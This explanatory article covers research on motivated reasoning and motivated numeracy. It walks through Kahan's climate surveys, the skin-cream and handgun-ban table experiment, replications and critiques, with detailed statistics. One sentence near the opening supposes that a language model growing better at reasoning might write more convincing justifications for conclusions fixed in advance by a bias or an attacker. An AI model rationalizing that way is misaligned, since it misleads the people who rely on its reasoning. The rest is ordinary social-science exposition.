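# Motivated Numeracy: Does Reasoning Skill Strengthen Rationalization in People, and What Would That Mean for AI?

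## What do motivated reasoning, identity-protective cognition and numeracy mean?

Motivated numeracy is the claim that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively to protect their political group's beliefs, so political opponents who have the skill disagree more than those who lack it. The name comes from an experiment that Yale law professor Dan Kahan ran with Peters and two other colleagues and reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). Participants read a table of made-up results about a handgun ban, and the most numerate split along political lines more sharply than the rest.

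That result casts doubt on the common hope that better teaching of science and mathematics would calm public disputes over facts such as the causes of climate change. Later studies have had mixed results, and several failed to find the effect. Psychologists and philosophers still argue about what the experiment measured. People who work on AI safety similarly worry that as a language model (a program that generates text) gets better at reasoning, it might also write more convincing justifications for a conclusion that a bias or an attacker has fixed in advance.

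### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

Motivated reasoning is an older idea than motivated numeracy and covers much more than politics. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of reasoning, and divided motives into accuracy goals (reaching the right conclusion, whatever it is) and directional goals (reaching a particular conclusion). Psychologists now mostly use "motivated reasoning" for cases where a directional goal prevails, although a person can hold both goals strongly at once, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*.

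Suppose a man who drinks six cups of coffee a day reads that coffee damages the heart. He remembers a grandmother who drank it into her nineties and a headline from last year with the opposite message, and he notices that the study had few participants. All of this may be true, but his wish to keep drinking coffee has affected which facts came to mind. A tea drinker reading the same article would probably not have looked for them.

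Kunda had tested a similar case, using an article about the dangers of caffeine to women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the article, consumption made no such difference. The men presumably held the same general beliefs about caffeine as the women, so those beliefs alone would not explain the pattern.

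People cannot simply believe what they like, however. According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that favour it, without noticing that the search is one-sided. They try to combine these into a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if the case holds up. In one study she reviewed, fans of a losing team regained faith in it when researchers drew their attention to a fluke that might have decided the game, but lost faith when there was no fluke to point to. Rationalization in the strict sense means producing reasons for a conclusion already settled on other grounds. Motivated reasoning differs because the person may still have to give the conclusion up.

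If people believe only what they can justify, those who are better at building justifications may have more room to believe what they want. Kunda suggested something similar about effort. She thought that a wish to be accurate, added to a wish for a particular answer, could deepen the bias, because harder thinking turns up more justifications, but she noted that nobody had seriously tested this. Ability is different from effort, though, and a capable person might equally be quicker to see that a justification is poor. Later findings are mixed. Hutmacher and colleagues list studies in which better scientific reasoning goes with less motivated reasoning and others in which able people use their abilities to defend what they already think.

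### Fast thinking, slow thinking and the tests

Much of the argument about skill relies on a distinction between two kinds of thinking. Psychologists call quick, effortless thinking System 1, and thinking that takes attention, motivation and learned rules System 2. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) illustrates System 1 with recognizing your maths teacher, and System 2 with working out the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places by hand.

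Other problems do bring a number to mind, but it is wrong. Frederick used three such problems to make the cognitive reflection test, which measures the habit of checking a first intuition. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the respondent has to work out the price of the ball.

The ball costs 5 cents. If its price is *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so *x* + *x* + 1.00 = 1.10, which gives 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The arithmetic is easy, and almost everyone who resists the first answer finds the correct one.

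Frederick had decent evidence that the wrong answer comes first even to people who get it right. In the margins of the question sheets he found "10 cents" crossed out next to "5 cents", never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while people who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had first thought of the wrong answer themselves. Across 35 studies with 3,428 respondents, most of them university students, a third got none of the three questions right and 17% got all three. The general public does worse. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) found that 13% of a sample of 1,750 US adults solved the bat-and-ball problem.

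*The numeric understanding measures* (Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues, 2023) defines numeracy as the ability to understand and use numeric information. People with low numeracy can count, sort and handle simple percentages, but interpreting data or working through several steps takes more skill. Less numerate people also react more to whether a label describes the same meat as 75% lean or 25% fatty. Researchers measure numeracy with short sets of word problems. One easy problem, reproduced in the UBC Sauder School of Business guide *Numeracy*, is to work out how many heads to expect from 1,000 flips of a fair coin.

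Kahan and colleagues define numeracy as the ability to calculate, but also include a disposition to engage with numbers reflectively. Silverstein and colleagues separate the two, and treat people's ratings of their own numeric ability and preferences as closer to motivation than to skill. The distinction matters because motivated numeracy is a claim about people who can do a calculation and sometimes don't. A test that combines ability and disposition makes it harder to tell whether a high scorer who misreads a table lacked the ability or didn't use it.

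The tests also overlap. Kahan and colleagues included the bat-and-ball problem in the numeracy scale they used in a 2012 survey, so results for numeracy and cognitive reflection may rest partly on the same question. Some tests are so easy that good reasoners all score near the top. The cognitive reflection test is so hard for many groups that scores cluster near zero, and its questions have appeared in print so often that some participants know the answers. These problems make it harder to rank people accurately by skill, and so harder to detect effects that depend on that ranking.

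Kahan's work disputes the pairing of System 1 with bias and System 2 with accuracy. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, he pointed out that goals can unconsciously steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes prone to this when they want an exciting result to be true.

### Two accounts of why people dispute facts

Americans disagree about whether the climate is warming because of human activity and whether carrying concealed weapons increases crime. These questions are partly about evidence, and much of the evidence is public. Kahan and his co-authors compare two competing explanations for why people still disagree.

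According to the science comprehension thesis, the problem is that ordinary people know little science, so they misread what scientists tell them and fall for those who want to mislead them. They also rely on fast, intuitive thinking (System 1), which leads them to overestimate vivid dangers such as terrorism and underestimate remote, abstract ones such as climate change. Defenders of this view explain political division by saying that people who cannot assess the evidence adopt their friends' views as a shortcut. If so, people who score highest on knowledge and numeracy should need the shortcut least, and political opponents should disagree less as their scores rise.

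The rival is the identity-protective cognition thesis. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep the beliefs that mark membership of one's group. Kahan argues that one person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, because a single voter or consumer is too small to matter. A mistaken belief therefore does him practically no harm, but breaking with his friends and colleagues can. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who confesses to anxiety about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who tells her department that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Colleagues might start to avoid either of them. So a person is better off reading the evidence in a way that keeps him in good standing with his group, and he may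 do this without being aware of it. The coffee drinker, by contrast, risks his own heart if he is wrong.

Identity-protective cognition is sensible for each person, but if all citizens do it, their society will be slow to agree on facts it needs for its own safety. Kahan and colleagues think this is uncommon, because very few facts become markers of group membership. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work against bacteria, for example, and on questions like that the researchers expect people with more reasoning skill to form better-informed views.

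The risk of falling out with their group gives people a reason to conform, but it doesn't explain why more skilled people should be further apart. On its own, it might suggest that skill makes no difference, since, as Kahan and his colleagues accept, anyone can work out what their friends think without understanding any data. Kahan suggests two further explanations. People who can handle complex evidence are better able to fight off counterarguments and work out where their side ought to stand on unfamiliar technical questions. They are also better at seeing what evidence means for their group's standing, so they feel threatened more often. Both explanations are plausible, but they were conjectures when he proposed them. In 2012, he and his co-authors had called their interpretation of the survey results provisional and asked for experiments.

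The science comprehension thesis implies that the gap between political groups shrinks as skill rises, while Kahan's version of the identity-protective thesis implies that it grows. The gap could also stay the same at every level of skill. That would count against the science comprehension thesis without supporting the idea that skill widens the gap, and people could still be protecting their identities.

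### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of this topic slide between four statements:

- People answer correctly more often when the correct answer suits their politics.
- In surveys, political opponents who score high on science knowledge or numeracy hold beliefs further apart than opponents who score low.
- In experiments, the advantage of a politically suitable answer is larger for numerate people.
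- Skilled people write better arguments for their own side.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence.

Congeniality bias is the tendency to solve a problem more often when its correct answer is congenial, meaning that it fits the solver's politics. Researchers can show the bias without measuring numeracy, by giving half the participants a version of a problem whose correct answer suits one party and the other half a version whose correct answer suits the other party. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with low numeracy solve 40% of congenial problems and 30% of uncongenial ones, and that people with high numeracy solve 80% and 70%. Both groups show a ten-point bias, so numeracy makes no difference to it.

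If the last figure were 55% instead of 70%, the bias would be ten points for the less numerate and 25 for the more numerate. This 15-point increase is the motivated numeracy effect. Measuring it requires estimating a difference between two differences, which takes far more participants than estimating one of them, so a small study may detect congeniality bias but be unable to show whether it grows with numeracy. Finding that it grows would not show why. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) reconstruct the mechanism Kahan describes and argue that it involves plenty of motivation to reason (a wish to work on the problem at all) but no motivated reasoning.

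Surveys of belief measure reasoning even less directly. A respondent who rates the danger of climate change from 0 to 10 is reporting a view that took years to form. If skilled respondents are more divided, they may have twisted the evidence, but they may also read more political news or know better which position belongs to their party. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan combines surveys and experiments into one case. He describes the polarization in surveys, then turns to experiments that "caught" people using their reasoning powers to protect a belief. That is a fair way to argue if the experiments hold up, but if they don't, we again don't know what explains the survey pattern.

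The claim about arguments is the closest to the worry about language models, but the handgun experiment cannot test it. Participants only chose between two statements about what the table showed, and a person could write excellent arguments for their own party and still read that table without bias. To test the claim, researchers would have to collect the reasons people give, preferably including reasons for the side they oppose, and have someone else judge how good those reasons are.

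## Are people who know more science further apart on political facts?

On a few issues, chiefly climate change and evolution, political opponents who know more science disagree more than those who know less. On most other scientific questions, people who reason well hold more accurate beliefs whichever party they support. These findings are more compatible than the dispute between the researchers might suggest, but a survey cannot show that skill causes the wider disagreement.

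### The 2012 climate survey

In their 2012 survey, Kahan and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,540 US adults how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity. Answers ran from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk) and averaged 5.7. Respondents also answered true-or-false questions about basic physics and biology, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and fourteen mathematical word problems. For most of the analysis, the researchers combined the two sets into one scale because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression.

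People who knew more science or were better with numbers worried slightly less about climate change. If people worried too little because they didn't understand the science, the better informed should have worried more. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so numeracy accounted for less than 1% of the differences in concern.

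Values accounted for far more. The researchers measured them on two scales. One ran from hierarchy to egalitarianism, with questions such as whether society should dramatically reduce inequalities between rich and poor or men and women. The other ran from individualism to communitarianism, with questions such as whether government should limit people's choices for the good of society. "Hierarchical individualists" scored in the top half on both scales, meaning they were comparatively at ease with social ranks and wanted people to look after themselves. "Egalitarian communitarians" scored in the bottom half on both. Most people in these groups were not extremists. The average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. Even so, hierarchical individualists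 rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4.

Higher combined scores were associated with more concern among egalitarian communitarians (r = 0.08) and less among hierarchical individualists (r = −0.12). Both correlations are small, and the evidence for each is modest (p = 0.03 for both). If there were no relation, about 3 samples in 100 would still show a correlation at least this strong.

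The standard deviation of the answers, a measure of their spread, was 3.4 points. If answers vary about that much within each group, a hierarchical individualist whose combined score is one standard deviation higher will, on average, rate the risk roughly 0.4 points lower (0.12 × 3.4), and an egalitarian communitarian roughly 0.3 points higher (0.08 × 3.4). The gap between the groups would then be about 3.6 points among people one standard deviation below the average score and 4.9 points among people one standard deviation above it. The score is therefore a weak predictor of any one person's view, and most of the gap is already present among low scorers, but the widening is not trivial.

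Kahan and colleagues found the same widening when they asked about nuclear power.

### Other issues, and a new one

Climate change and nuclear power are both environmental risks, and the pattern might be limited to such risks. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked at six issues in the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans. They measured education by highest qualification, science courses taken and score on a science test.

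Liberals and conservatives with high test scores were further apart than those with low scores on stem cell research, human evolution and climate change. Those who had taken more science courses were further apart on the same three issues and on the Big Bang. Similarly, fundamentalists and religious liberals with more general education were further apart on stem cells, the Big Bang and evolution. Education made no such difference on genetically modified foods and nanotechnology, which were controversial but had not split Americans along party lines. This fits Kahan's view that only a few facts become signs of group membership.

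The climate result is the shakiest of these because it rests on only 141 people. Some of the questions were also poor. The climate question asked respondents to assume that climate change was happening and say how much it concerned them. The questions on evolution and the Big Bang did not let respondents separate what scientists believe from what they believe themselves, so a creationist who knew what biologists think had no good way to show it.

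Opinions on most of these issues had settled years before the surveys, but COVID-19 let researchers follow a disagreement from near its start. In *Ability-related political polarization in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Shoots-Reinhard, Goodwin and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,267 Americans in five waves between February and July 2020, and also analysed a nationally representative panel of 4,494. Liberals saw the virus as riskier than conservatives did and reacted to it with more negative emotion, and these differences were larger among people with greater verbal ability.

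Numeric ability did not predict polarization in the same way, which is a problem for motivated numeracy in particular. The researchers, including Ellen Peters, a co-author of the 2012 survey, concluded that polarization may depend more on verbal knowledge than on selective use of quantitative skill. The 2012 survey did not measure verbal ability separately, so its combined scale may have measured verbal ability as well as skill with numbers.

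### Where skill goes with accuracy

Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, argue that researchers have generalized from a few unusual issues. They wrote 17 statements on topics that a separate group of Americans had judged politically divisive, and showed them to two samples of 691 and 1,018 people. The topics included global warming, vaccines, detox treatments, homeopathy and the gender wage gap. They measured skill by combining the cognitive reflection test, a scale of willingness to change one's mind in response to evidence, and a test of resistance to meaningless sentences that sound profound, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events".

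They then calculated the correlation between skill and agreement with the scientific position separately for each party, issue and sample, which makes 68 correlations. More skilled people agreed more with the scientific position in 40 cases and less in 6, and the other 22 showed no detectable relation. The table gives the results for six of the issues. A positive number means more skilled members of that party agreed more with the scientific position.

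| Issue | Democrats (sample of 691) | Republicans (sample of 691) | Democrats (sample of 1,018) | Republicans (sample of 1,018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Big Bang | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Nuclear power safety | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vaccine safety | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

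On vaccines and genetically modified food, more skilled people in both parties were closer to the scientific position. On global warming, evolution and the Big Bang, skill was associated with acceptance among Democrats and rejection among Republicans, but only in the larger sample. Nearly half of that sample failed an attention check. The researchers had planned to exclude these people but kept them, though they report that the correlations were very similar either way.

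Whether this counts against Kahan depends on what his thesis predicts. Pennycook and his co-authors say it predicts that more skilled Republicans will be further from the science on global warming than less skilled ones, and that finding no difference between them is not enough. By that standard, only three issues in one sample qualify. But the distance between the parties also grows when skill matters more for one than for the other. In the smaller sample, skilled Democrats accepted global warming more than unskilled ones did and skilled Republicans did not, so the parties were further apart among skilled people there too. Pennycook and his co-authors found party differences of this general kind on 12 of the 17 issues. The gap can widen this way without any rationalization by Democrats, who may simply be learning. That leaves the question of why skilled Republicans don't learn the same thing,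 and Pennycook and his co-authors accept that political motives may be reducing the benefit of skill.

Most of the 17 issues also turned out not to be divisive, though people had expected them all to be. Only global warming and a statement about biological sex correlated above 0.20 with political ideology in both samples. The identity-protective thesis doesn't apply to detox treatments if Republicans and Democrats don't disagree about them. So the 40 cases out of 68 are good evidence that skill usually helps, but rather little evidence about its effect on the few issues where party loyalty is at stake.

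Pennycook and his co-authors therefore ran two experiments on global warming itself. Participants rated their agreement with six arguments, three for human-caused climate change and three against, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half were told to "view the information through a political lens". If skilled people are more divided because they are better at reasoning toward conclusions that suit their politics, strengthening the political motive should divide them more than it divides less skilled people.

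The results went the other way. In the second experiment, with 911 people, the ordinary instructions produced the familiar pattern. The gap between ratings of congenial and uncongenial arguments was about 32 points wider for people with a perfect cognitive reflection score than for people who scored zero. Under the political instruction, it was only about 5 points wider. The first experiment, with 808 people, showed the same tendency less clearly. Skilled partisans may have been reading the arguments politically even without the instruction, which would explain why their gap did not grow, but not why it shrank.

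For *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, Pennycook (2021) and three co-authors showed 21 false claims about the virus to about 650 people in each country in March 2020. Here too, people with more skill, which in this study included numeracy and science knowledge, believed fewer of the false claims. The correlations between skill and belief in the claims were −0.46 in the United States, −0.40 in the United Kingdom and −0.34 in Canada, and they were about as strong for conservatives as for liberals.

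By December, more skilled Americans in both parties still held fewer false beliefs, but the correlation was now weaker among strong Republicans (r = −0.21) than among strong Democrats (r = −0.43). More skilled strong Democrats also saw more risk in the virus than less skilled ones (r = 0.32), while skill had no clear relation to perceived risk among strong Republicans (r = −0.07). The gap in perceived risk between the parties therefore grew with skill, much as Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues had found. The two teams seem to disagree partly because they emphasized different outcomes. How worried a person should be has no single right answer, whereas the claims on Pennycook's list were false.

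### Why a survey cannot show that skill causes the gap

A survey could find that polarization rises with skill even if skill has no effect on how people reason about politics, because skilled people may be more likely to follow political news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two parties are 6 points apart on some question among people who follow political news every day, and 2 points apart among everyone else. If half of skilled people and a fifth of unskilled people follow the news daily, the average gap is 4 points among skilled people and 2.8 among unskilled people.

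The news people choose and trust may help explain this pattern. In *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* (Dolan, 2021), Shoots-Reinhard said that people with more verbal ability were more selective about political news, with liberals turning to the New York Times and conservatives to Fox News. Pennycook's team found that once they accounted for which news outlets people trusted, party identification no longer changed the relation between skill and false beliefs, although it still changed the relation between skill and perceived risk.

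Politicians are a useful comparison because following politics is their job. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* covers 18,995 politicians and citizens in eight countries. Left and right were further apart on human-caused climate change among the politicians than among the citizens. In the whole sample, people on the far right scored more than two points lower than people on the far left on a seven-point measure of belief in human-caused climate change, while education made almost no difference to average belief.

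Confidence may also explain the polarization. Drummond and Fischhoff point out that education may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge, which would push both sides towards firmer positions. Earlier studies found that people who merely think they know a lot about science are also more polarized. Skill at building justifications can't easily explain that result, since these people may not have the skill.

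Educated people are also more likely to know their party's position, so their survey answers may express loyalty as much as belief. Kahan designed a test of climate knowledge to separate what people know from the identity they express, as he explains in *Climate science literacy, critical reasoning, and independent thinking*, a post on the blog of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project.

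Researchers can measure some of these things and adjust for them, as Pennycook's team did with trust in the news, but the adjustment is hard to interpret. If a conservative trusts Fox News because he is a conservative, his identity has shaped his beliefs through his choice of channel, and adjusting for that choice removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. If he is a conservative because he grew up watching Fox News, the adjustment is correct. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases with a survey taken at one time.

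A more direct approach is to give people evidence and see whether those who know more science treat it less fairly. In a national survey experiment, *Politicized climate science*, Fischer, Huff and Said (2022) found that, as usual, Americans who knew more science had more polarized beliefs. They also found strong motivated reasoning in how people interpreted evidence about the climate. But there was little sign that motivated reasoning was stronger in people who knew more science, or that new evidence drove those people further apart. In their words, "the science literate were polarized, but science literacy was not polarizing". The study could have missed a real effect, especially since a difference between differences is hard to detect, but its result is what one would expect if the views of people who know more science had already diverged for other reasons.

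## What did the skin-cream and gun-control experiment find?

Skill with numbers helped people read a table of invented results about a skin cream, whatever their politics. When the same numbers described a handgun ban, skill mainly helped people whose politics fit the correct answer, so the gap between political opponents was wider among numerate people than among everyone else. The evidence for a gap is strong, but the evidence that it grew with numeracy is much weaker and comes from one problem about one political issue.

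Kahan and colleagues ran the experiment online in April and May 2013 with 1,111 US adults recruited by the polling firm YouGov. They posted a draft that September, and a journal published the paper in 2017. Unlike the climate surveys, the experiment gave people new evidence and asked a question with a right answer. The researchers had made up the data, so nobody could have learned the answer from the news.

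### The table and the two shortcuts

Some participants read that medical researchers had developed a cream for skin rashes and had tried it on one group of patients but not on another. The text pointed out that new treatments sometimes make rashes worse, and that rashes sometimes get better or worse on their own. It then gave the results after two weeks:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
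| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't.

Patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who didn't. Of the 298 patients who used it (223 + 75), 223 got better, or 74.8%. Of the 128 who didn't (107 + 21), 107 got better, or 83.6%, which is almost nine percentage points higher.

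Earlier research on problems of this kind had found that most people don't compare the two percentages. Many look only at the top row, see that 223 patients got better and 75 got worse, and conclude that the cream works, ignoring the patients who didn't use it, most of whom also got better. Others look down the left-hand column and see that 223 patients got better with the cream and 107 without it, but more than twice as many patients used the cream. If the untreated group had also contained 298 people, about 249 of them would have got better at that group's actual recovery rate.

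With many tables, either shortcut could lead to the right answer by luck. Kahan and colleagues chose these four numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer. People guessing at random would be right about half the time, so if fewer than half of a group answer correctly, its members are probably using shortcuts and not just guessing.

### Four versions of one problem

Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped, so 223 was the number of treated patients whose rash got worse. In this version, the shortcuts suggest that the cream is harmful, but the correct answer is that it helps, since 25.2% of treated patients got better, compared with 16.4% of untreated patients.

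The remaining participants read about a city government deciding whether to ban private citizens from carrying concealed handguns in public. Officials were unsure whether a ban would lower crime by reducing the number of people carrying weapons, or raise it by making it harder for law-abiding people to defend themselves. The rows of the table now stood for cities with and without a ban, and the columns for whether crime had gone down or up over the following year. The researchers again made two versions by swapping the headings. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

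| Heading above 223 and 107 | Answer from either shortcut | Correct answer | Whose politics the correct answer suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash got better | The cream helps | The cream harms | Neither side |
| Rash got worse | The cream harms | The cream helps | Neither side |
| Crime decreased | The ban reduces crime | The ban increases crime | Conservative Republicans |
| Crime increased | The ban increases crime | The ban reduces crime | Liberal Democrats |

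The skin-cream versions show how well people at each level of numeracy can do the arithmetic when they have no political stake in the result. Comparing the two handgun versions separates the effect of politics from that of ability. If conservatives were simply worse at reading tables, they would do worse than liberals on both, so if they do better on one and worse on the other, the difference must have something to do with which answer the table supports.

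In the handgun versions, whenever the correct answer is welcome, the shortcut answer is unwelcome. At a glance, the last version in the table seems to show that a ban increases crime, which is unwelcome to a liberal. Kahan and colleagues expected numerate people to look again when they disliked their first impression, and to stop there when they liked it. Less numerate people might dislike the first impression just as much, but fewer of them would be able to find the mistake.

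The researchers measured politics by combining a seven-point question about party with a five-point question about ideology. They measured numeracy with nine word problems, including all three questions from the cognitive reflection test. People solved 3.7 of the nine on average. Those on the conservative half of the political scale solved an average of 0.3 more problems than those on the liberal half.

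### How many people got it right

Across all four versions, 59% of participants chose the wrong statement, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

Numeracy made a clear difference on the skin-cream table only near the top of the scale. Among people who had solved at least four of the nine numeracy problems, roughly the better half of the sample, only 48% read the table correctly. That rose to 75% among people who had solved seven or more, which put them at or above the 90th percentile. Liberals and conservatives with the same numeracy did about equally well.

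Among people at or above the 90th percentile in numeracy, 57% of those who saw a handgun version were right, which is 18 points lower than for those who saw a skin-cream version. Mother Jones' *Politics Destroys Math Ability* (2013) estimated that only about 30 liberals and 30 conservatives were highly numerate and saw a handgun version. If about 60 people at this level also saw a skin-cream version, the margin of error on the 18-point difference is roughly 17 points.

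The 57% figure also combines people who would have liked the correct answer with people who would not, and the dispute is about how those two groups differ.

### How the gap grew

To estimate that difference, Kahan and colleagues used a logistic regression, a statistical model of how the chance of a correct answer varies with a person's numeracy, their politics and the version they saw. They then used the model to estimate that chance for liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans who had solved either three numeracy problems ("low numeracy") or seven ("high numeracy"). The figures below are therefore estimates based on the whole sample, not counts of the few people who fit each description.

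Among partisans with low numeracy, those whose political views fit the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose views conflicted with it, with a margin of error of 10 points. Among partisans with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points, with a margin of 14. The motivated numeracy effect is the growth in this gap, which was 20 points with a margin of 16, so the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

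In the draft of the paper, Kahan and colleagues give these figures explicitly as percentage points and break them down by party and version. The table shows how much more likely a highly numerate person was to answer correctly than a less numerate person with the same politics who saw the same version.

| Person | Correct answer | Congenial? | Gain from high numeracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
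| Liberal Democrat | The ban reduces crime | Yes | 32 points | ±20 |
| Conservative Republican | The ban increases crime | Yes | 21 points | ±16 |
| Liberal Democrat | The ban increases crime | No | 11 points | ±20 |
| Conservative Republican | The ban reduces crime | No | 3 points | ±16 |

The average gain was 26.5 points when the correct answer was congenial and 7 points when it was not. The difference is 19.5 points, which rounds to the reported 20.

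### What journalists got wrong

Popular accounts often report that numerate people did worse than others on the political problem. WBUR's *Facts Be Damned* (2013) describes the smarter participants as "more wrong than the less numerate subjects". Overstreet and Muller introduce *On These Questions, Smarter People Do Worse*, their video about the experiment for the science channel Veritasium, with the claim that "being better at math can make you worse at math problems".

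Kahan and colleagues found that highly numerate people did much better than less numerate people on congenial data, and about as well or slightly better on uncongenial data. The gap widened because the gains were much larger on congenial data; none of the four gains was negative. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Numbers Get Politicized* correctly reports that when the table showed that the ban had failed, liberals who were good with numbers were hardly more likely to see it than liberals who were not.

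The mistake probably comes from mixing up two comparisons. Highly numerate people given the handgun problem did worse than those given the skin-cream problem, so politics seems to have removed much of their usual advantage. But they still did no worse than less numerate people given the handgun problem.

If the four gains count equally, highly numerate people were about 17 points more likely than less numerate people to answer the handgun problem correctly. Higher numeracy therefore went with both fewer mistakes and more polarization. This result could be mildly encouraging to someone who cares mostly about whether citizens read evidence correctly, but not to someone who cares about whether they agree.

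The results for uncongenial data are also less precise than summaries suggest. Kahan and colleagues describe the 3-point and 11-point gains as no meaningful advantage, and argue that their sample was large enough to treat a non-significant result as no effect. That may be fair for a simple correlation across all 1,111 people, but the margins of error on these gains, 16 and 20 points, leave room for a substantial benefit from numeracy or a moderate loss. The experiment gives no good reason to think that numeracy hurts people on uncongenial data, but it doesn't rule out a benefit.

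### How strong the evidence is

The regression gives stronger evidence for the congeniality bias than for its growth with numeracy. A *z*-score is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers conventionally treat a score above 1.96 as evidence of a real effect. The term for the congeniality bias, which measures how much the influence of politics differs between the two handgun versions, has a *z*-score of 6.02, which chance alone would almost never produce. The term for the growth of this bias with numeracy has a *z*-score of 2.17, which chance alone would match or exceed about 3 times in 100.

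Kahan and colleagues warn that individual terms in a model like this are hard to interpret, and they prefer the estimated gap. But that estimate, 20 points with a margin of error of 16, isn't much firmer. A result this uncertain needs replication, and at least one attempt, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found motivated reasoning but did not find that numeracy strengthened it.

Most of the growth in the gap between liberals and conservatives also came from one version of the experiment. When the correct answer was that the ban reduces crime, high numeracy added 32 points for liberals and 3 for conservatives, widening the gap by 29 points. When the correct answer was that the ban increases crime, it added 21 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, widening the gap by 10. The margins of error are too wide to show that the two versions really differ. Still, using the experiment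 as evidence that skill polarizes both parties equally means relying on an average of two rather different figures.

The researchers also found a difference they hadn't expected. A person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points (±12) more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when they showed that it decreased crime. The researchers suggest that many participants, including liberals, already expected such a ban to fail. If they are right, prior beliefs affected people's answers about as much as party did at low numeracy, which makes it harder to attribute the results to group loyalty.

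Kahan and colleagues rule out the explanation that all participants ignored the numbers and picked their party's answer. If they had, less numerate partisans would have been right as often as numerate ones when the correct answer suited their side, and they were not. Some people may still have answered this way. The 25-point gap at low numeracy is what one would expect if about a quarter of less numerate people chose their side's answer without reading the table and the rest answered without bias.

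They also report, without giving the figures, that the effects are even more dramatic when they sort people by cultural values, as they did in their climate survey, instead of by party and ideology.

The researchers decided which table each person saw, so differences between the versions are due to the tables. Comparisons between more and less numerate people have the same weakness as the surveys, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Numerate people may, for example, have firmer views about guns.

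Defenders of the science comprehension thesis tend to propose better science teaching or handing decisions to expert regulators. Kahan and colleagues think that teaching is valuable for other reasons but will not end political disputes over facts, and that regulators need not take over. They would rather keep factual questions from becoming signs of party membership. That may be good advice, but they did not teach anyone numeracy, so they could not observe whether a person who gains the skill moves further from political opponents.

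### An earlier experiment with the cognitive reflection test

Kahan had already looked for a similar pattern in July 2012, in an experiment that did not involve reading data. The 1,750 US adults in the sample, also recruited by YouGov, took the three-question cognitive reflection test and got an average of 0.65 answers right. They then judged whether the test was any good.

All participants read that psychologists believe the test measures how reflective and open-minded someone is. The control group read nothing more. A second group also read that, in a recent study, people who accept evidence of climate change had scored higher than people who reject it, which would imply that believers are more open-minded than sceptics. A third group read instead that sceptics had scored higher. Participants then rated, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that the test "supplies good evidence of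 how reflective and open-minded someone is".

Participants in every group had the psychologists' opinion and their own experience of taking the test as reasons to trust it. The groups differed only in which side looked better.

| What participants read about the test | Average rating, left-leaning participants | Average rating, right-leaning participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about climate change | 3.0 | 3.0 |
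| People who accept climate change score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| People who reject climate change score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

People on each side rated the test more highly when their own side did well on it. Liberals and conservatives shifted by similar amounts (0.86 and 0.75 points), and the difference could easily be chance. Conservatives also did not score lower on the test. These results count against some psychologists' view that conservatives are especially prone to motivated reasoning because they are less reflective.

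Kahan then compared people who had answered two questions correctly with people who had answered none. A fifth of the sample got two or more right, and about 60% got none. Among participants who read that climate sceptics score higher, partisan disagreement about the test was 28 percentage points wider for high scorers than for low scorers, with a margin of error of 19 points. Among those who read that believers score higher, it was only 8 points wider, with a margin of error of 11, so there may have been no difference. Kahan's thesis predicted clearly wider disagreement among high scorers in both groups.

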